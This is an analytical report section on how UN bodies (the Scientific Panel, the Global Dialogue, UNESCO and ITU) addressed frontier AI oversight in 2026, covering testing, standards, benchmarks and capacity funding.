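The Panel's main product is an annual report that resolution 79/325 requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel can report that outsiders rarely get to check a developer's safety tests, but it can't recommend that governments require such checks. The preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, and the first full report is due in 2027. The Panel can also publish shorter briefs between reports, and it released one on capacity-building the day before the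 Bridgetown summit. The brief explained how countries can find a model's weaknesses by testing it in their own languages, but didn't recommend a treaty or regulator.

This restraint has a drawback. As the UN (2026) explained when it released the preliminary report, governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Because the panel cannot recommend precautions, it can only describe this problem and leave the answer to governments.

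The Panel's remit, like the Dialogue's, is civilian. This boundary is awkward for frontier models because the same model can write a company's software and search an enemy's network for flaws. The Panel can assess how good models are at hacking in general, but it has no mandate to examine what a defence ministry has built with them, even if the ministry's version is more dangerous.

The selection process leaves the Panel open to criticism of its independence. Guterres wants the UN to have a larger role in AI, and he had a lot of discretion in choosing the 40 names because there were about 65 candidates for each seat. Many leading AI researchers also work for AI companies, or depend on companies or governments for funding. A government that dislikes a finding can attribute it to the influence of the UN or the members' employers.

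The Panel's rules address some of this. Members serve in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Because the Panel has 40 members, these limits keep any single government or company far from a majority. The Secretary-General can't appoint anyone without the Assembly's consent. The ban on prescriptions also makes it harder for members to present their political preferences as science.

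These rules do more to protect the Panel's judgement than its evidence. The Panel synthesises existing research and cannot demand a developer's internal test results. Even if all forty experts were entirely independent, they would still depend on what companies publish and what government testers are free to share. Access to models could fix this in a way that more disclosure rules for the members can't.

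The co-chairs can also mix evidence with advocacy. When the preliminary report came out, Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. She may be right, but this is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, and 40 experts could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about it.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Most of the world's governments attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

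Guterres later said that 111 of these countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because they could all take part in the Assembly's resolutions. But the claim fits the advisory body's finding that 118 countries were outside the main initiatives, and is a good argument for the Dialogue. For perhaps two-thirds of the delegations, the Dialogue was the first meeting devoted to AI governance in which they could take part.

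The organisers divided the programme into four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*:

- what AI makes possible, and how it affects economies, societies and cultures
- the gaps between countries in skills and connections
- safety and trust, including ways to make different countries' rules work together
- human rights, including openness about AI systems and human control over them

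The formal result of the meeting was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records what they heard, so a state can disagree with a passage without breaking any promise. As GDN Online reported at the time, states did not meet to negotiate a treaty.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging. First, AI has great promise for development, provided countries build capacity and don't just get access. Second, gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation. Third, human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout the AI life cycle. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN should bring them together.

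None of these areas mentions frontier models, testing before release, the security of model weights or outside access to laboratories. The reference to the whole life cycle covers development in principle, but it doesn't assign anyone a task. Based on these four points, Accascina's description of the UN fits the Dialogue well.

The omission came despite interest among the people running the sessions. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led the theme on safe AI. According to a UN transcript, she told delegates that the world does not need more AI principles, but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She and her co-leader went further in a September Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), arguing that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests against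 agreed thresholds.

Others in Geneva discussed the same subjects outside the Dialogue. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the German political foundation FES, describes a meeting of experts on a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. The meeting centred on a study of the policies of eight powers, including the United States, China, the EU and India. The study found common ground on measures for frontier models and on evaluation before deployment. If that is right, the main host states already agree on more than the co-chairs' four points suggest, though agreeing that evaluation is useful is a much smaller step than letting foreigners do it.

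The Dialogue is also weakly connected to the Panel. The Panel presented its findings in Geneva, but Bogantes Zamora and Finlay complain that scientists and diplomats work separately. They want a formal channel for the evidence before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Delegates currently don't have to respond to the Panel's findings, but such a channel could require them to, for instance on the finding that developers choose most of what government testers see.

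Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and that it will be most useful for helping other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica proposed a first set of shared terms, risk categories, incident reports and multilingual tests by 2027. These would help a health ministry reuse another country's test results. They would also lay some of the groundwork for supply-side rules, because states can't compare evaluations of a frontier model if the evaluations measure different things. But the ministry could reuse test results for released models without any laboratory giving outsiders access.

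### The Secretary-General's move towards the supply side

On the day the Dialogue opened, Guterres went further than the co-chairs' summary. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), but he didn't say who should do the evaluating or what would happen to a model that failed.

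He made a more specific proposal about children, a pledge that no company would deploy a system children can access without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. This would set a condition on release, but only for companies that volunteered. He also asked AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. Data centres are part of the supply side, but neither request would reveal what the models running in them can do.

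By September, several heads of AI companies were calling for slower development, and Guterres began to talk about pace. At a press conference on the 16th, he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This matters for supply-side rules because a company that stops training without being able to confirm that its rivals have stopped too may lose its lead. Verifying a pause requires someone to inspect data centres or training records, which is much more than the UN had asked for in July.

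Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to contact each other, exchange information and agree on common guard rails. He did not claim that job for the UN. He thought a serious international summit would make sense at the right moment, but there was no time to prepare one for the General Assembly's meeting the following week. At that meeting, in his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI.

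The Security Council took up the subject the next day, 23 September. Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked states to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for international safeguards. Both men were requesting supply-side rules that their own companies would have to follow.

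The two main host states were less willing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques in technology and encouraged countries to promote open-source models. Neither position rules out all cooperation on testing, but both countries have a veto in the Security Council, so it can't impose an inspection system on either.

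### What Guterres proposed at Bridgetown, and what states agreed

The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda.

At the close, Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica lists its proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", and support so that every country can carry these out. The important change was in the call for independent oversight, which he had requested in July for systems that children can reach and now extended to advanced models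 in general, whoever uses them.

He also said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require a developer to delay a model if testers couldn't keep up, as when AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August. The framework's published outline doesn't include the power to order such a delay.

It is also unclear who would oversee the models. Three days before the summit, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," but something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. On that description, the independent evaluators could all be national bodies. Britain's AISI might examine a model under the framework as it does now, with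 the developer's permission. The framework would then standardise the tests and perhaps share the results, without creating the UN evaluation unit that Accascina wants.

A national approach would suit countries that already have good testers but would do much less for the rest. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A government that can't staff such a team is unlikely to evaluate a frontier model, even if it has the right to. It would need to rely on someone else's results, so the framework would have to specify who may see them.

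Guterres presented his proposed framework as "a call from Bridgetown", but he was asking states to start talks, and they had not yet agreed on its contents. The organisers had planned only pledges and calls to action, with no negotiated outcome. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, which is a demand-side request.

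According to Mottley's account, participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This was probably the call led by Norway and Finland, since Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister said afterwards that the summit had heeded it. Twenty-two countries had backed that call on 21 September, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November. Support grew quickly, but more than four-fifths of UN members had still not signed. Signatories made a political commitment outside the UN, so signing didn't mean they accepted Guterres's framework.

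On 24 November, Guterres repeated his case at the Security Council, using almost the same words about common baselines as in July. He added that states should work towards the framework, with "credible and independent oversight". According to Xinhua, he also said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

By then Guterres had about five weeks left in office, and he wanted states to finish the framework within a year, so his successor will have to do most of the work. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General can't abolish the Global Dialogue, because it rests on an Assembly resolution, but could give it less priority. The framework is more vulnerable because so far it rests on Guterres's call. The Dialogue in May 2027 would be an obvious place to take up the framework, six months before his deadline.

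### The Global Fund and the capacity network

While Guterres was asking for oversight of advanced models, the UN continued its older demand-side programme. The programme's two main parts began as recommendations from the UN's AI Advisory Body.

The first is a network of training and research centres that would share expertise, computing power and data. By July 2026, more than 20 states had nominated centres. A ministry could ask a centre to train its staff or help it test a diagnostic assistant, and centres that serve speakers of the same language could share test cases.

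The other part is a Global Fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion. He said in July that he would soon submit recommendations on the fund to the Assembly, but the fund was still a proposal in November. By his estimate, private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, so the fund would equal about 0.6% of that amount.

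If a third of the money went on advanced chips at $30,000 each, the fund could buy about 33,000. Divided equally among the 134 members of the G77, the UN's main group of developing countries, that is roughly 250 chips per country, with buildings and electricity still to be paid for. A country could use the chips to run open-weight models and adapt them to local languages, but not to train a frontier model. The advisory body anticipated this limit in 2024, when none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It said it was unrealistic to promise compute that even the richest countries struggle to get, and aimed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide".

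The fund and the network could still contribute to oversight. People who have learned to test a chatbot for dangerous medical errors in Swahili have some of the skills needed to evaluate a new frontier model, and they would notice failures that testers in London or San Francisco would miss. The framework could give them a role by requiring tests in more languages before release. Without such a requirement, or an invitation from the developer, they would get access to the model only when its other customers did.

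## UNESCO: ethics rules on paper and in national practice

UNESCO's members agreed on rules for AI development well before the General Assembly did. According to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), all 193 of them approved the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They chose a recommendation instead of a treaty, and in its opening clauses they invited governments to apply it "on a voluntary basis".

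### A definition that includes developers

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the life cycle of an AI system as running from "research, design and development" through deployment and use to dismantling, and including trade and financing. It calls anyone involved in at least one stage an "AI actor", a term that covers a researcher who trains a frontier model, an investor who pays for the chips and a nurse who types in a patient's symptoms. This scope is much broader than Accascina's description of the UN's work.

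The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination repeats this definition in its *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which ITU and UNESCO led for a group of more than 40 UN bodies. The paper lists the quality of training data and the interpretability of models among the matters to govern, and says that discussions of enforcement should consider audits, inspections and certification for AI systems. These are suggestions for UN bodies and place no duties on developers.

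Most of the Recommendation's eleven policy chapters also concern use, in areas such as education, culture, health and jobs. The clauses that affect developers are scattered among them. These are the main ones:

| Paragraph | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | States and AI actors | Respect human rights and protect the environment throughout the life cycle |
| 51 | AI actors | Test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market |
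| 53 | Governments | Set rules for impact assessments that cover algorithms, data and design, with outside review |
| 64 | States and international organisations | Develop standards with measurable levels of safety and transparency |
| 66 | States | Make AI actors disclose and combat stereotyping, and ensure that training data doesn't foster prejudice |
| 120 | Developers that export | Keep to their home country's ethical standards abroad |

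Paragraph 51 comes closest to imposing a duty on a frontier developer. It predates the General Assembly's clause on testing by more than two years and is more specific about who should test, but it leaves testing to the AI actors themselves. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can find flaws in banks' software. Nobody has the task of deciding whether the model threatens human rights, and the company can run the tests itself and release the model whatever the results. If only the company's own staff use the model, the clause doesn't apply because the model never reaches the market. The Recommendation also has no compute or capability threshold and no clause on publishing a model's weights.

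Paragraph 42 sets out a host state's main responsibility and covers AI actors within a state's "effective territory and control". On a strict reading, China should make sure its developers respect human rights at every stage from training to sale. But states should do this in accordance with national and international law, and the paragraph doesn't require them to pass new laws on AI development.

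In paragraph 64, UNESCO's members called for standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors could judge systems objectively. Five years later, in 2026, Guterres was still asking for common baselines for frontier systems.

Paragraph 120 could help people in countries that have no AI law. If a developer's home country expects it to explain why its system rejected a loan application, the developer should offer the same explanation to a customer in Malawi, but the customer has no way to insist on this.

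The clauses on use are often more precise. Under them, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, humans should always make the final decision on a diagnosis, and a public authority should consider whether AI is appropriate before using it. A health ministry could copy these clauses into its own rules without a developer's help.

### How a country assesses its readiness

UNESCO launched two tools in Prague in December 2022 to help governments apply the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines an AI system.

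UNESCO says its members asked for the first tool because they were at different stages of AI development. UNESCO staff worked with an expert group to turn the Recommendation's broad headings into more concrete indicators, according to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*. The headings include law, infrastructure, education, science, the economy and culture. The main aim is to find out whether a country's existing laws, policies and institutions can cope with AI.

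A government that volunteers for an assessment divides the work with UNESCO and can bring in universities, companies and consultants. For example, PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes how the consultancy and UNESCO launched a joint assessment of the country's readiness to deploy AI ethically. The assessment produces a report on the country's strengths and gaps, with policy advice that the government doesn't have to follow.

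Bangladesh's report came out in November 2025, and UNESCO (2026) announced the launch of one for Laos in January. India's report is especially relevant to the supply side because India wants to build its own models. According to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, UNESCO and India's IT ministry developed the report with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the work.

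The Indian assessment covers how prepared the country is to develop AI as well as to deploy it. UNESCO reports that Tim Curtis, who heads its South Asia office, said at the launch that India's future with AI would depend partly on the safeguards developers include from the start. But a national assessment examines the conditions in which companies work, such as laws and infrastructure. India could do well on it even if one of its companies released a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had tested.

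### Assessing an AI system

The Ethical Impact Assessment deals more directly with the model. Under the Recommendation, governments should set out a procedure for these assessments, particularly for public authorities. Assessors look for effects on human rights, workers, the environment and vulnerable groups. They should involve the public and, where appropriate, publish their findings.

A health ministry that wanted an AI diagnostic assistant for rural clinics could work through the tool's questions before buying one. It could answer the questions about patients and nurses itself, but would need the developer's help with those about training data and design. The Recommendation supports asking for this help. Paragraph 53 calls for oversight that makes it possible to assess "algorithms, data and design processes", and under paragraph 39 developers may have to share code or datasets when there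 are serious threats to human rights.

If a foreign developer refuses to answer, the ministry can't compel it. The ministry can decide not to buy the assistant, and under paragraph 57 it should prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations. The tool can therefore influence a developer that wants the sale, but it gives the ministry no new right to inspect the model.

### Whether the tools have changed anything

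UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, said in 2026 that countries were increasingly turning the Recommendation into policies, strategies and institutions, according to the Saudi news outlet Ajel. He may be right, but he leads the organisation that promotes the Recommendation. Also, a government that volunteers for an assessment was probably already interested in AI policy.

Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the assessors found strong legal foundations in the country, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Those laws and the national AI agency existed before the assessment, so neither resulted from it, though it may influence what the government does next.

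Similar wording in a later law doesn't prove that UNESCO's Recommendation influenced it. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans social scoring, as the Recommendation advises. But the European Commission had proposed its ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation.

There is no good evidence yet that either tool has changed what governments buy. To test for such an effect, researchers would need to compare contracts from before and after an assessment, ideally also with those of similar countries that hadn't done one. The Recommendation provides for a method to evaluate whether AI ethics policies work. In *Review of management and administration*, written for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, Goitsemang (2026) found that UNESCO's evaluations overall had improved, but that the organisation did not yet use the findings systematically in its planning.

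In September 2026 UNESCO held its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, as acknowledging that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. She said the forum would explore how to put into practice the ethical principles that UNESCO's members had adopted nearly five years earlier.

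### Working with companies and regulators

UNESCO has also approached companies directly. In February 2024 Microsoft, Lenovo, Salesforce and several others signed an agreement to apply the Recommendation's principles when they design and deploy AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Because the agreement covers design, it extends to the supply side, but it doesn't let UNESCO inspect the companies' laboratories. The UN white paper suggests that UN bodies could support both voluntary and mandatory reporting by companies, though a government would still have to pass a law to make reporting mandatory.

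UNESCO may be better able to influence developers through regulators with legal powers. With EU funding, it has worked with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure to help European authorities prepare to supervise AI. These authorities can investigate many of the systems that companies sell in their countries. But the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so better-trained national regulators would mostly improve oversight of applications.

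### Whether voluntary ethics can constrain a developer

A developer in a close race has little reason to follow a voluntary principle that would delay its next model by three months. It could lose customers by waiting and would face no penalty for ignoring UNESCO. Many of the Recommendation's clauses are also too general for anyone to prove a violation. Paragraph 51, for instance, calls for developers to test risky systems "broadly", and almost any company could claim to have done so.

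Governments have a lot of freedom too. At the Riyadh forum, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority, said that countries should share principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures. This flexibility makes it easier for very different governments to support the same text. It also means two countries could both claim to follow the Recommendation while holding developers to very different standards.

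Defenders of the Recommendation can reply that UNESCO's members meant it to work alongside other measures. They wanted governments to promote its values through new laws where necessary, and encouraged them to consider mutually recognised certification schemes. Health ministries would also have more leverage over a developer if they all used the same impact assessment rather than their own.

This reply is good for problems that buyers care about, which often include bias, privacy and unexplained decisions. It is much less convincing for dangerous capabilities. A ministry that wants a model to summarise medical notes has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid in another country. Even if the ministry asked and refused to buy the model, the attacker could still use it.

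### The American withdrawal

The United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. It announced the decision in July 2025, about two years after rejoining. Axios' *What to know about UNESCO* (2025) quotes a White House spokesperson's complaint that the organisation supports "woke, divisive cultural and social causes".

UNESCO said the US withdrawal would have a limited financial impact. Audrey Azoulay, then its Director-General, said the US provided 8% of the total budget, down from nearly 20% a decade earlier, according to Courthouse News. But The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it* reports that she also said the withdrawal would affect UNESCO's activities or force it to look for other money.

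Goitsemang is more worried and expects the withdrawal to destabilise the budget. The United States pays 22% of the assessed contributions, the dues that members owe. It was due to pay $75 million in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The US Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. That amount is consistent with both percentages, since it would be 8% of a total of about $940 million a year, or 22% of about $340 million in dues.

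The loss of dues matters because donors have tied much of UNESCO's other income to particular projects. When the United States and Israel stopped paying in 2011, UNESCO cut staff, postponed or cancelled some activities and came to depend more on such donors. Goitsemang warns that donors' preferences can displace the goals members have agreed on. Readiness assessments could continue with outside money, as in India, but donors might then have more say over which countries get one.

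The withdrawal will have less effect on UNESCO's influence over American developers, which was already small. The United States was not a member when the member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021. It rejoined in July 2023, so the voluntary clauses on host states will have applied to it for only about three and a half years. China, the other main host of frontier developers, remains a member, so the clauses still apply to it.

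UNESCO will also lose regular contact with American officials who could put its ideas into law. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* argues that the United States, too, loses its place in discussions on subjects such as generative AI in education. American companies can still sign agreements with UNESCO, as Microsoft did, and they will have to follow its principles wherever a foreign government writes them into a law or a contract.

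## ITU: technical standards, model benchmarks and access

In 2021, UNESCO's members called for AI standards with measurable levels of safety. UNESCO doesn't write technical standards, but ITU, which has 194 member states, does. Its standards include ones for video compression and the digital certificates that secure websites. ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has counted about 140 ITU standards that relate to AI and another hundred in progress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Global Cooperation Needed to Manage Space Resources, Says ITU Chief*. One of the existing standards, Recommendation F.748.44, describes how to benchmark foundation models. These models, which include frontier models, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

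### How an ITU standard is made

A government or company proposes a topic to a study group, a standing committee of specialists. Members send in written contributions, an editor combines them into a draft, and the group revises it until no serious objections remain. Companies, research institutes and universities can take part if they join ITU's standardisation sector, and company engineers often write much of the text.

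ITU has two procedures for approving standards. In the faster one, the study group consents to a draft and members then have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial objection, the draft becomes a Recommendation. In the slower one, used for standards with regulatory or policy implications, ITU formally consults governments, and a single government can stop the approval by opposing it at the final meeting.

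F.748.44 went through the faster procedure, which means ITU's members treated the benchmark as a technical document. Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, consented to it on 24 January 2025, and it was approved on 16 March. A benchmark that could block a model's release would have regulatory implications, so it would probably have to go through the slower procedure, where the United States or China could veto it.

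### How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies adopt many ITU standards because their products would be much less useful without them. For example, a phone that couldn't play the usual video formats would be hard to sell, even though no law requires it to. Companies have much less reason to adopt a benchmark, because a model works just as well without being tested.

Buyers can supply some of the missing pressure to use standards. For example, a health ministry could require bidders for a diagnostic assistant to report their results under F.748.44. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, said international standards give companies credibility and access to markets (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

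Trade law also favours international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply more readily to a hospital robot than to a model sold over the internet.

A legislature can make a standard compulsory by naming it in a law. The duty to comply then comes from the law, and a court or regulator in that country enforces it.

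### What F.748.44 measures

The standard lists six things to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. It also covers test questions, methods and tools, with separate clauses on automated and manual evaluation. The questions vary in difficulty and can be multiple-choice or need a marker's judgement, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*. The official summary in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) says the benchmark can help companies analyse and improve their models and help users choose products.

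A health ministry could use this method to compare how well two models summarise referral letters, and how much their accuracy falls when the letters contain typing errors. That would be better than relying on the tests each supplier chooses.

None of the standard's headings covers dangerous capabilities, and the knowledge test may even reward them, because a model that knows more about viruses will tend to score higher on biology questions. That knowledge is useful to a medical school but may also be a biosecurity risk. To assess the risk, a biosecurity official would need to test, with the safeguards removed, whether the model can guide a novice through the steps where novices usually fail.

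The headings also don't include a pass mark, a designated tester or a decision about release. Developers can test their own models, and customers can test them through the paid service. A developer can still release a model that gets poor results.

A companion standard, F.748.77, which ITU approved in December 2025, deals a little more with safety. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes a workflow that runs from preparing the tests to analysing the results, with security among the criteria. Security includes how well a model copes with adversarial inputs, which are designed to make it fail. Publishing the results is optional, so buyers may see mostly favourable ones.

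ITU's cybersecurity committee, Study Group 17, also started work in December 2025 on guidelines for a security benchmark (ITU, *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB*, 2025). Security benchmarks often test whether an attacker can manipulate a model, but evaluators of frontier models also need to know whether the model could attack someone else.

### China's part in testing and standards

At ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues report that the initiative calls on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capabilities. The testing system is based on F.748.44, and its backers describe it as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI.

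Pooling test questions could help most with languages that few testers speak. A Kenyan university might contribute medical questions in Swahili and use another university's questions in Amharic. But an organisation has to keep part of the question bank secret so that developers can't train their models on it, and developers have to trust that organisation not to give the questions to their competitors.

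Many American companies would find it hard to trust a Chinese state institute with this, just as Chinese companies might distrust CAISI. They would probably be even less willing to hand over an unreleased model. The initiative can still be useful for released models, especially open-weight ones, because every participant can run them independently and check the others' results.

China also has a commercial reason to promote common benchmarks. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) describes how Chinese officials at the summit presented open-source models as a development tool for lower-income countries, in contrast to more restrictive and expensive American ones. If a free Chinese model scored almost as well as an American one on an ITU benchmark, the result would be good advertising for the Chinese model. This is a reason to have testers from several countries choose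 the questions, though it doesn't make the benchmark wrong.

ITU also launched two focus groups at the summit, which prepare material for study groups but can't approve standards. The group on embodied AI deals with AI in robots and other physical machines. Its leaders are Chinese, and it will next meet in Hangzhou. The group on AI agents works on verifying their identity, with support from Huawei, China Mobile, Thales and the French and Korean governments. An identity standard might help a bank trace an agent that had tried to open a fraudulent account. But a criminal could run an agent without credentials, so the bank would also have to refuse agents it couldn't identify. Rules like these mostly govern how AI is used.

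Arnaud Taddei, the Broadcom strategist who chairs Study Group 17, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while China has "planned it". But the United States has the most private-sector participants in ITU, according to Broadband Breakfast, though only eight of its universities are members. The two countries seem to differ more in priorities than in numbers. Chinese institutions have focused on evaluation and robotics standards, while leading American developers arrange most of their pre-release testing with American and British government institutes.

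Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy. For now this influence is limited, because developers can ignore F.748.44 and buyers can add their own tests. It would grow considerably if the scores became compulsory in a large market.

### AI for Good and its Global Commission

ITU is better known for AI for Good, which promotes useful applications of AI and helps countries adopt them. The AI for Good summit and a parallel forum on the information society together drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

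ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026) reports that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI. Developing countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of data centre capacity. To widen access, ITU offers countries policy support and training, and its AI for Good Sandbox provides open datasets, computing resources and open-source tools. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that ITU's members have also adopted a resolution, proposed by Egypt, that tasks its development sector with providing technical assistance and training.

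On 2 July 2026, Bogdan-Martin launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of Salesforce, Marc Benioff. Tanner and colleagues count about 44 members. They include leaders from Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Singapore, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments have no representatives on the commission.

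Some of these companies train frontier models or make the chips for them, but the Commission's stated priorities don't include how outsiders should test a model before release. At its first meeting, on 8 July, it concentrated on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* (2022) also mentions the limitations of large language models, access to reliable data in many languages, and whether workers are ready for AI. The Commission can recommend and persuade, but it can't make rules.

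ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) presents an open letter in which more than 45 organisations and experts objected to the Commission's membership and asked for strong representation of civil society and academia. Sonia Livingstone, a signatory and child safety expert at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from the people AI affects. Their limited representation is a serious weakness in a body that wants to build trust. A company executive may learn that millions of people use a health chatbot but not hear from the patients it misled. The Commission has said that more members will join, so it could still add the missing representation.

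Stokel-Walker also doubts how much a voluntary commission can achieve. ITU and UNESCO set up a similar Broadband Commission in 2010, and a quarter of the world's population is still offline. However, roughly 70% was offline then. Most of the improvement probably came from cheaper phones and private investment, so the Broadband Commission's record isn't clear evidence for or against such bodies.

### How ITU describes its own role

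ITU reports on its AI work to its governing Council under three headings: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. It has asked for additional money for this work, according to the secretary-general's 2026 *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*. None of the headings refers to supervising developers.

The supply side does appear in the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), which summarises an ITU meeting held a year before the UN's Global Dialogue. The co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, head of the United Arab Emirates' telecoms regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. They wrote that governing compute and large foundation models becomes more important as models grow more capable. They called for "robust risk assessments" and accountability frameworks, and described benchmarks and audit protocols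 as foundational.

Accascina's "single posture" therefore doesn't quite fit ITU either. But those passages take up two of the statement's ten points, and much of the rest concerns inclusion, skills and applications. The passages don't specify who should assess a model or what should happen if it fails. Neither the statement nor the later summary of the Global Dialogue commits any government to anything.

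### The dispute before Doha

ITU's highest decision-making body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. In Bucharest in 2022, it adopted Resolution 214 on AI, based on proposals from the United States, Canada and European countries. Before the next meeting, in Doha in November 2026, the United States sought drastic changes to the resolution. According to Anthony Rutkowski's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* in CircleID, the American draft would have prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics, removed references to shared concerns, and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

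The change of name followed a September order from the State Department, which told diplomats who deal with international organisations to use the new term, after President Trump tried to rebrand the technology, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The proposed prohibition matters much more than the name. It might have allowed a benchmark for comparing products, but probably not a test that regulators could use to approve models.

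African countries, Arab states, European countries and Australia each submitted changes to the resolution, and China, India and Vietnam submitted a joint proposal. Rutkowski describes all five proposals as modest. So the main division was between the United States and the other proposers, not between China and the West.

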